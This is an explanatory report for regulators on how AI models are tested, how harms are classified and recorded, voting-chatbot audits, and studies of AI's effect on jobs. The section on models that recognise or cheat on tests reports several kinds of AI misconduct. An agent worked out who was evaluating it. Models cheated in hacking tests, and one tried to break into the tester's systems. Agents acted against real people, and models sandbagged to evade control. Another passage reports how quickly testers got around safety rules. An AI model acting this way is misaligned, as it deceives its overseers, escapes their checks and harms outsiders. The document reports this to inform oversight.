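Testers need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model. The American centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported. The EU can demand access by law, as the previous section explained. Testers need no agreement for open-weight models, because anyone can download them.

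This difference in access may help explain what the two bodies publish. The 2026 assessments that NIST lists include those of four models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and, jointly with the British, Kimi K3. AISI has also published findings on leading American models, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An official in a third country may therefore learn more about American models from AISI than from NIST.

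These reports let officials check a developer's claims. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used its own tests alongside the results that the developer, Z.ai, had reported. The reports also help officials estimate how soon a dangerous ability found in a closed model will appear in one that anyone can download. CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

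The two estimates don't conflict, because the American one combines tests from several fields and the British one covers only hacking. An official preparing hospitals for AI-enabled hacking should plan on the British estimate, because it is specific to hacking and implies there is less time to prepare.

A country with no testing body of its own can at least use methods developed by others. An international network of testing institutes, whose ten members include Kenya, Singapore and the EU, completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

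### Testing the model or testing people

Most government tests are automated. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test it developed with the American centre. Its 600 chemistry questions concern procedures that people could use for good or harm. About 30 frontier models took the test and generally answered about half the questions correctly, while the best answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Even when models recognised that a question had dangerous uses, they usually answered it. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

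Evaluators can rerun an automated test on every new model with little effort. But a model that answers chemistry questions well may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Regulators want to know the "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Measuring this requires human volunteers and a comparison group. The methods are still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence, is a draft open for comment until February 2027.

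*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff gave safety training but no technical help, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

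The participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant.

The smaller measures mostly favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, a gap that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single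 AI model.

The headline result is weak evidence of safety, even for the models in the trial. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish, but so few people in either group did that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The pooled estimate is more useful because it shows that a very large effect on the average task is unlikely.

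### What the trial can tell a regulator about later models

Whether the result applies to later models depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked the manual skill that comes from practice, even good written advice would not help them much. If the models gave bad advice, better models could make a large difference.

Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the cause in the participants' chats and lab notebooks. In the DNA task, participants had to pick the right pieces from a set of 17. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them (21%) went on to build the correct DNA, which made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle.

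But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may explain part of the poor result, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

A regulator shouldn't cite the trial as evidence that current models are safe. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, and note that better tools and more practised users could change the outcome. The trial also doesn't show that current models are dangerous in a novice's hands, since a novice with correct advice about DNA may still fail to keep cells alive. Someone would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out how much they help novices.

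Repeating the trial is slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, the results came out in February 2026 and the reanalysis followed in November. A sensible compromise is to use occasional trials to find the steps where people get stuck, then build automated tests for those steps and run them on every new model. If models suddenly improve at a step that used to stop most novices, another trial is probably due.

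### No failures in 300 trials

Small tests can also miss rare failures. For example, the consumer regulator from the first section worries about how the chat app treats people in distress. Evaluators send the app 300 different messages from imaginary users in crisis, and it responds safely every time.

If the app's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of a safe response to any one message would be 0.99. The chance of 300 safe responses in a row would be

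0.99^300 ≈ 0.049.

An app that fails in one of every 100 conversations would pass this test about one time in 20. So at the usual 95% confidence, the evaluators can rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million such conversations.

When a test produces no failures, evaluators can estimate the highest failure rate consistent with the result by dividing three by the number of trials. They need about 30,000 trials without a failure to bring that rate down to one in 10,000, and three million for one in a million.

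The shortcut works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A regulator learns little more from three hundred rewordings of the same message than from one. Real conversations can also go on for weeks, and an app that handles a first message well may do worse on the two-hundredth.

Failure is more likely when someone is trying to cause it. If each attempt to get around a safeguard had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For deliberate misuse, the time skilled attackers need is a more informative measure. According to the UK government, AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for a later generation, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

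No number of trials can show how likely a global catastrophe is, so officials also use probability estimates, which a later section covers.

### Scores that mislead

Evaluators use standard tests called benchmarks to compare models, but once every leading model gets nearly everything right, the scores no longer show which is more capable or by how much. METR (2026) observes that this is happening to many benchmarks that compare models with people. For regulators, the more serious loss is evidence of what models can't do. As long as models fail an easy test, it gives some assurance that they can't do the harder task it stands for. Once they pass, only a harder test can restore that assurance.

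A model can also get an inflated score if the test's questions and answers end up in its training data, because it may simply recall them. Scale therefore kept DualChem's questions away from developers. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones.

NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general, ExecutiveGov reported. DualChem's top score of 67% is exact for its 600 questions. If those were a random sample of all such chemistry questions, the top model's general accuracy would probably be between 63% and 71%. But if the model had seen the questions in training, its general accuracy could be far below that range, and no statistical formula would reveal this.

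Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination but also stops outsiders from finding its mistakes. A government could let a second country's testers, and nobody else, check the questions.

Weak elicitation lowers scores. Evaluators usually cap the computing power that an AI agent may use on a task, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that agents succeed more often when the cap is raised. According to The Decoder, success rates rose by as much as 25% across seven benchmarks, and newer models gained the most. A cap that was high enough for older models may therefore hide much of the improvement in newer ones.

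METR suggests that evaluators report a single number if extra spending hardly changes the score, and use a measure that takes the spending into account if it changes the score a lot. With that measure, a regulator can look up the result for an attacker's likely budget, which is larger for a state intelligence agency than for an individual.

### Models that recognise or cheat on tests

Besides these problems, models may behave differently in a test than they do elsewhere. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

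A model that recognises a test could behave better than it would in real use. It could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) explains that AISI found models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but at the end of 2025 had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. These findings are a year old and may not hold for newer models.

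Cheating also distorts scores. A model that steals the answer gets credit for a skill it may not have, although stealing the answer is sometimes a worrying skill in itself. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In one case, a configuration error had made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitoring may miss some attempts.

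In a later and more serious incident, agents in an AISI hacking test took sustained action against real people and organisations in a small number of runs. AISI had given them internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. The institute disclosed this in August and paused its riskiest tests. It then tightened internet access and began monitoring tests in real time, and by 1 October it was able to resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The tighter controls are necessary, but an agent without free use of the internet may appear less capable in tests than it would be in a criminal's hands.

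In response to incidents of this kind, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government. It defines an incident as a significant action that an AI system takes without instruction and that compromises an operator's controls, whether or not anyone is injured. This definition would cover many of the near misses that the reporting laws in the previous section leave out.

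In December 2026 AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Questions to ask about any test result

When a company or an institute presents a result, a regulator can ask:

- Which threat do the tasks stand for, and what did the evaluators leave out to make the test safe or affordable?
- Did they test the version on sale, an earlier one, or one without its safeguards?
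- What tools and how much computing power did the model get, and was its score still rising when they stopped?
- How many independent trials did they run, and what is the highest failure rate that the result still allows?
- Could the model have seen the questions in training or recognised the test, and who read the transcripts to check for cheating?
- How well would people have done without the model?
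- Who set the threshold, did they set it before the test, and what must the company do if the model crosses it?
- Who paid for the test, who could have blocked publication, and which other results remain unpublished?
- Has the company changed the model or given it new tools since the test? If so, who will run the test again, and when?

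## Classifying and recording social harms

Tests can show how a chatbot might hurt someone, but the consumer regulator from the first section also has complaints from people a chatbot may already have hurt. One parent says their child stopped seeing friends. A voter got the wrong registration deadline, and a customer can't find out why a bank refused a loan. To compare these complaints with last year's or another country's, officials need shared categories and a consistent way of recording cases.

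### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers had already sorted the risks of AI many times, but their lists didn't match. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) found in *The AI Risk Repository* that even a shared word such as "privacy" could mean different things in different lists. They set out to combine the lists in one public database, now run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

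The AI Risk Repository records 777 risks from 43 documents, with a quotation and page number for each risk. Its researchers found lists of AI risks by searching academic databases, using rules set in advance for what to include. They then asked the people who wrote those lists to suggest others, and followed citations backwards and forwards.

"The AI Risk Repository" tried to sort risks into the existing classification scheme that fitted best, changed the categories where a risk didn't fit, and then tried again. It ended up with two schemes, because some documents grouped risks by how they arise ("Humans create dangerous AI by mistake") and others by a narrower hazard ("Noisy Training Data").

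In the causal taxonomy, a coder records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" option for unclear cases. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors
- human-computer interaction
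- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- failures and limitations of AI systems

The domains now have 24 subdomains. The newest covers risks that arise when several AI systems interact.

The MIT AI Risk Repository has more than doubled in size since 2024. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues count 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks in *The AI risk repository* (2026). The repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes the nine most recently added frameworks. Two came from studies of real incidents, one covering 499 reported incidents with generative AI and the other 135 incidents with chatbots.

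A danger that appears in ten frameworks can have ten entries, so the 1,725 entries cover fewer than 1,725 separate dangers. The entries also reflect what authors chose to write about. In the first version, 63% of the documents mentioned unfair discrimination, and only 24% mentioned overreliance on AI and unsafe use, the subdomain that includes emotional dependence on chatbots. A regulator can't infer from these figures that discrimination is the more common harm.

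The repository is more useful as a checklist. No document in the original review covered more than 16 of the 23 subdomains the repository then had, so a ministry that adopted any one of those frameworks would have missed at least seven. Officials can also look for gaps in the rules. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how researchers sorted more than 1,000 governance documents using taxonomies that cover the same risks.

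### Coding one case

The first section described a 14-year-old boy who became absorbed in a fantasy with a chatbot that didn't suggest help in response to his distress. The obvious causal code for this case is AI, unintentional and after deployment. Its subject fits well under "overreliance and unsafe use", which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines to include emotional dependence on AI and inappropriate relationships with it.

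But a second coder could reasonably disagree. If the company designed the app to keep children talking for as long as possible, the cause was a human decision made before deployment. The coder could also classify the subject differently. If the chatbot encouraged a user to self-harm, the case would also fit "exposure to toxic content", which includes encouraging harmful action. If the chatbot's safeguards worked in short conversations but failed in long ones, the case would fit "lack of capability or robustness".

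The choice of code affects what the regulator does next. An official who codes a case as a faulty answer will ask the company to fix the chatbot's answers, while one who codes it as a design decision will ask for the company's internal targets for time spent in the app. Two people should therefore code each serious case independently and discuss any differences. They should also record the facts separately from the codes, so that somebody can recode the case if a court later establishes what the company intended.

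### How incident records are made

The repository mostly lists possible harms. Officials can learn about harms that have already happened from incident records, which come from news stories, volunteers or the companies themselves.

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, relies on people to submit articles and other public documents. Editors check whether a report describes an alleged harm or near miss involving AI. They then add it to the entry for that event, or create a new entry if there isn't one. The OECD's monitor relies more on software, which scans the news, picks out articles about harm from AI and groups those that seem to describe the same event. The monitor also includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm but didn't.

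Besides the duties on general-purpose models described earlier, the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers, to report serious incidents. They must report to the authority that supervises such products in the country where the incident happened.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | EU reports on high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
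| Source | Public documents that people submit | News articles that software collects | The system's provider |
| Screening | Editors look for an alleged harm or near miss | Software selects and groups articles | The provider applies the legal definition |
| Coding | Editors identify the alleged developer, deployer and victims | Software assigns categories such as type of harm | The provider describes the incident and investigates its cause |
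| Publication | Public, with links to sources | Public, with links to sources | No general duty to publish |

The public databases can include cases that a company would rather not discuss, but their editors can't demand its records. For example, they couldn't learn that OpenAI's agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in until OpenAI disclosed it. Under the compulsory system, a regulator can obtain a system's activity logs and find out which version was running. But a provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. It must first establish that its system caused or probably caused the harm, which delays the report if the provider is slow to see the connection.

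A companion chatbot is unlikely to count as a high-risk system. If it runs on one of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the model's provider attributes a death linked to the chatbot to the model, the AI Office might still learn of the death under the rules for those models, though probably later than journalists would.

The MIT researchers also run an incident tracker, which applies their risk domains and causal codes to cases from the AI Incident Database. It also classifies each case by severity, type of harm, affected people and alleged developer. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tells users to keep reported incidents separate from predicted risks. A regulator who finds the same incident in both the tracker and the database has only one piece of evidence, because the tracker's cases come from the database.

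### Counts and rates

Suppose a country's regulator receives 100 reports of harm from chatbots in a year when people hold ten million conversations with them. The next year it receives 150 reports, and a newspaper announces that harm from AI is up by half. But people held 30 million conversations that year. The rates are:

100 ÷ 10 million = 10 reports per million conversations

150 ÷ 30 million = 5 reports per million conversations

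Reports rose by half while use tripled, so reports per conversation fell by half. The company could truthfully say that its product now draws fewer complaints for the same amount of use. The newspaper would also be right that complaints had risen, which matters to the officials who handle them.

Neither has shown how the amount of harm changed, because not everyone who suffers harm reports it. If people reported one in ten harms in the first year, the 100 reports would mean there were 1,000 harms. If they reported only one in 20 in the second year, the 150 reports would mean there were 3,000. The true rate would then be 100 harms per million conversations in both years, but three times as many people would have been hurt in the second.

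The regulator needs to know how much people use the product and what share of harms they report. The company can supply usage figures, ideally broken down by age, because the rate of harm across all users can hide a much higher rate among children. To estimate the share of harms reported, the regulator could survey a random sample of users and ask what went wrong and whether they told anyone.

### Harms that nobody reports

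The share of harms that reach the public databases also depends on what journalists find interesting. A death followed by a lawsuit against a famous company will probably lead to hundreds of articles, while a thousand teenagers sleeping badly because they talk to a chatbot until 3 a.m. may lead to none. After one case makes headlines, reporters look for similar ones, so the number of recorded harms can rise even if the product has become no more dangerous.

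Language also affects which incidents are recorded. The OECD's monitor began with English-language news, and volunteers tend to submit articles in languages they can read. The software that mistranslated notes for Tigrinya speakers at the clinics in the first section could make 50 dangerous errors a year without any of them appearing in either database. An official who compares countries by their number of incidents may mainly be measuring differences in news coverage.

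Incident counts can overstate harm when they include several reports of the same event. Slattery and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the AI Incident Database contained more than 3,000 real-world instances of harm or near harm. That number probably counts reports, since the database then had fewer than 1,000 separate incidents. Counts can also understate harm, as when a single entry covers a faulty benefits system that cut off payments to thousands of families.

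Some victims don't know there is anything to report. A customer who is refused a loan may never learn that an AI system recommended the refusal, and couldn't tell from one refusal whether the system treats some groups worse than others. Other victims know they were harmed but are too ashamed to report it, as often happens with fraud and sexual images.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists. Suppose one database has 80 chatbot incidents and another has 60, and 40 are in both. The first database therefore has 40 of the second's 60 cases, or two thirds. If it catches two thirds of all cases, the total is

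80 ÷ (2/3) = 120.

The two databases together have 100 different cases and, judging by how much they overlap, would be missing about 20 more. This estimate is reliable only if the lists are independent and every case has a similar chance of getting onto them. Databases that draw on the same newspapers are not independent, so they overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. A regulator would get a better estimate by comparing a news database with records from a helpline or a hospital, though it would still miss people who never told anyone.

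### Auditing chatbots on voting

Regulators can avoid some of these problems by looking for harm themselves. In an audit, researchers ask a product the same questions many times and check the answers, so they know how many answers they examined.

Before the American elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned an audit of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions and applied them to 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that they had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

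In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or misstated a fact. A smaller share, 5.9%, could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The second figure is the better measure of harm because some errors don't affect what a voter does.

According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If the sample had the same number of answers from each product, the share for the other four must have averaged about 7%.

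So 13.9% is not the chance that a typical voter gets a bad answer. If half of voters' questions went to ChatGPT, 45% went to those other four and the rest were split evenly between Claude and Copilot, about 10% of the answers would be bad. These shares are invented, but a regulator could ask the companies for the real ones.

Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An audit that counted only wrong answers would miss this gap, and could even score a product higher for refusing difficult questions. In the MIT taxonomy, the gap belongs under unequal performance across groups, while an answer that gives a wrong deadline belongs under false or misleading information.

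Other audits that year found quite different error rates:

- Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, described a September study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated.
- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of answers about elections had at least one factual error.
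- The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every American county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, found that the chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time.

These results don't necessarily conflict. The September study also counted incomplete answers, and a voter guide contains far more facts than an answer about one deadline. If each fact has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 independent facts has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. Regulators should therefore be wary of any error rate reported without the questions and marking rules.

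Audits can also help find the cause. Schaul and Duncan traced many of the mistakes to websites with wrong information that also appeared to be AI-generated. The States United Democracy Center, an American non-profit, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. A company could fix this fairly easily by linking to the official site in every answer about voting.

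Because companies keep changing their products, an audit goes out of date quickly. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring so that policymakers and the public can understand how AI affects politics. Each round of monitoring needs a sample large enough to show a change. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, collected 400 answers from each of six models, with questions tailored to ten states. With 400 answers, an error rate of 14% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so a fall to 12% the next month could easily be chance.

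### Assessing effects on rights in advance

An audit of this kind needs a product to test, but *Article 27* of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to consider possible harm before they start using one. Public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment for most kinds of high-risk system. Banks that use AI to assess borrowers and insurers that use it to price life or health cover must do the same.

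In the assessment, the organisation describes what it will use the system for, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups of people it may affect. It then sets out the specific harms those people could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. This includes how people, such as a customer refused a loan, can complain.

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments, which the AI Office wrote with help from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The Commission's announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, invites comments until 15 January 2027 and calls for volunteers to try the draft on their own systems. From 2 December 2027, organisations must carry out the assessments, send the results to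 the supervising authority and update them when the facts change.

Organisations also need a way to judge how serious each possible harm is. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises EU-funded researchers but is not official EU guidance. In *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, Rijo (2026) explains that assessors rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numerical scores or averages across rights.

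The ban on averages is sensible. Suppose a bank scores its system's risks as 1 out of 4 for privacy, 1 for freedom of expression and 4 for discrimination. The average is 2, so a manager could call the overall risk moderate. But the two low scores don't reduce the harm to customers who can't get a mortgage because of their ethnic origin. Averages cause similar trouble when governments rank social harms against other kinds of risk, as a later section explains.

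An impact assessment is a prediction by an organisation that wants to use the system. A bank may not know how its supplier trained the model, and a council with too few lawyers could rush through the questionnaire. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the organisation must abandon its plans. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the article is only a minimum standard, so national authorities may examine systems more rigorously before public bodies use them. They could, for example, compare each assessment with the complaints that arrive a year later and question organisations whose predictions were badly wrong.

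### Yearly assessments by large platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers harms that build up across millions of users. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must consider illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

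A company must assess how the design of its service, such as its recommendation software or advertising, contributes to these risks. It must then reduce the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit every year. It later publishes the assessment and the audit report, but may remove confidential information from them. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

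These rules also cover ChatGPT. Lena-Maria Böswald, whose analysis Uuk summarises, sees the Digital Services Act as the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use. She thinks the documents OpenAI produces under the AI Act can inform the yearly assessment under the Digital Services Act. She also suggests that the Commission's two enforcement teams develop a shared risk matrix, a grid for rating risks. Without one, the teams could rate the same danger to teenagers differently.

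A companion app with five million European users, many of them teenagers, may fall outside both kinds of assessment. It is too small for the yearly platform assessments, and Article 27 does not cover private entertainment services. Ordinary consumer and data-protection law still applies, but the regulator may have to wait for complaints. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil-society groups, discussed AI companions as a possible subject for its advice.

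The consumer regulator doesn't need to wait for that advice. Its staff could open test accounts that give teenagers' ages, hold the same scripted conversations for several weeks, and count how often the app fails to suggest help to a user in distress.

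## Measuring effects on jobs, output and markets

The labour ministry officials in the first section worried that firms would stop hiring junior staff. No incident database would show this, because a graduate who never gets an interview can't tell whether AI played a part. The ministry has to look for the effect in employment statistics, which also reflect interest rates, the aftermath of the pandemic and many other factors. Researchers have become quite good at spotting groups of workers who are falling behind, but they still struggle to show that AI is the cause.

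### Exposure scores

Most studies start by sorting jobs by how much of the work AI could do. They usually take the tasks in each job from O*NET, a US government database. For a widely used set of scores from 2024, Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

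Suppose a bookkeeper has ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1, two score 0.5 and four score 0. The job's exposure score is

(4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.5.

Researchers then rank occupations by score and divide them into fifths. Software developers are in the most exposed fifth, while many cleaning and manual jobs are in the least exposed.

The score measures what is technically possible, not whether any employer has bought the software or how it would affect bookkeepers' jobs. If AI halves the time needed for half of a bookkeeper's tasks, a firm might employ fewer bookkeepers, or it might keep them all by cutting its prices and winning more customers.

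Jobs exposed to AI also tend to be held by graduates. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of American payroll records, found that no more than 35% of workers had a college degree in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Anything else that hurt graduates' job prospects could therefore look like an effect of AI.

### What AI companies know about use

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do. Anthropic uses its model Claude to sort users' conversations with Claude, and publishes the results as an index. The index estimates what share of conversations relate to each O*NET task, and separates those in which the user hands the task over from those in which the user works on it with Claude.

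Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared this index with payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth between November 2022 and June 2026 was about ten percentage points lower in occupations whose use of Claude leaned one standard deviation (a measure of how widely occupations differ) further towards automation. Collaborative use was not significantly associated with employment in that age group, and was associated with slightly faster growth among workers aged 41 to 49. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the best evidence that AI is partly responsible for the slower growth among young workers.

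But the index covers only one company's customers. Its early release included only Anthropic's consumer app, and later releases added use through other firms' software, so a change between releases may partly reflect a change in what Anthropic counted. The company also can't see whether a user acted on an answer. If OpenAI sorts its conversations differently, a ministry can't simply add the two companies' figures.

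### Payroll and tax records

Payroll records show who has a job and what it pays. The American study, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses data from ADP, a payroll company whose client firms employ more than 26 million workers in total. It follows a fixed set of these firms, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. That sample is large enough to track 22-year-olds in a single type of job. The version published in August 2026 covers employment up to June.

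ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical American firms, and they employ more people in exposed occupations. About 30% of the records lacked a job title, so the researchers filled in what they could from the same worker's other records. The pay figures leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, so the study could miss cuts to these.

Danish tax authorities collect monthly earnings, hours and occupations for every job in the country. These records don't have the gaps that ADP's do, but neither set shows which employers use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) adds that information by linking the Danish records to a survey of workers.

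### Difference-in-differences

Both studies compare how two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose employment in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 92, while employment in comparable jobs rises from 100 to 104. The estimated effect is

(92 − 100) − (104 − 100) = −12 points.

The estimate is right only if the exposed jobs would also have grown to 104 without AI, as the comparable jobs did. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. They can't observe what would have happened without AI, but they can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. If exposed jobs were already falling five points further behind the comparable jobs over each period of the same length, and that trend continued, AI would explain at most seven of the 12 points.

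People moving between the groups can also distort the result. Suppose employment would have stayed at 100 in both groups without AI, and the four additional comparable jobs went to people who couldn't find exposed ones. Total employment then fell by four, from 200 to 196, but the method still gives minus 12. That figure measures the change in the gap between the groups, but a newspaper could easily report it as the number of jobs destroyed.

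### The American payroll study

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations had fallen by about 11%, while in the other three fifths it had grown by about 10%. The difference is 21 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues express it as a shortfall from where employment would be if it had kept pace:

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%.

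By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, which matches the United Nations panel's figure in the first section. The headline figure in the study's original version, from August 2025, was 13%, but it came from a model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. An official who compares 13% with 19% will therefore overestimate how quickly the gap has grown.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth, so there is no sign of mass job losses in the records. Young people in exposed occupations fared worse because firms hired fewer of them, even though they left their jobs at a lower rate than before.

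During the pandemic, young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI rose relative to the least exposed jobs, gaining 13 points by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Some 13 of those points reversed the earlier gain, but the other 17 took young workers below their position before the pandemic, which is hard to explain as a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole decline.

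Education is a more serious problem. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 points to nine, and is only weakly significant, after adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation. The payroll data can't show whether the adjusted figure is closer to the effect of AI. It is closer if the pandemic left graduates less prepared for work, but if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect that the study is meant to measure.

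The gap is also much smaller in the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about two points, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP payroll data. The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, which a change in the survey's weighting may partly explain. A ministry can therefore rely on the payroll data more for office industries than for the whole economy.

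### The Danish study

Humlum and Vestergaard studied 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and teachers. Their latest survey, in late 2024, reached 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT appeared. They made the same before-and-after comparison between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and workplaces that didn't.

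The study previously titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found that chatbots had average effects close to zero on earnings and hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots every day earned no more as a result. The March 2026 version keeps that result but puts more weight on how work changed inside firms, where people took on new tasks such as checking AI output.

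| | American study | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
| Latest data | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Comparison | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | Adopters and non-adopters within exposed occupations |
| How it identifies AI | By what AI could do in each occupation | By what workers say they and their employers do |
| Main finding | 19% employment shortfall at ages 22 to 25 | No average effect above 2% on earnings or hours |
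| What it can easily miss | Whether the employers use AI | Effects that adopters and non-adopters share |

### Why the two studies disagree

The United Nations panel thought the same technology might have different effects under different institutions. The latest version of the Danish study makes this less convincing. Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, according to Humlum and Vestergaard. The two countries also look fairly similar when researchers measure them the same way. When Humlum and Vestergaard analyzed Denmark by occupation and age, as the American research did, they too found falling employment among young workers in several exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing.

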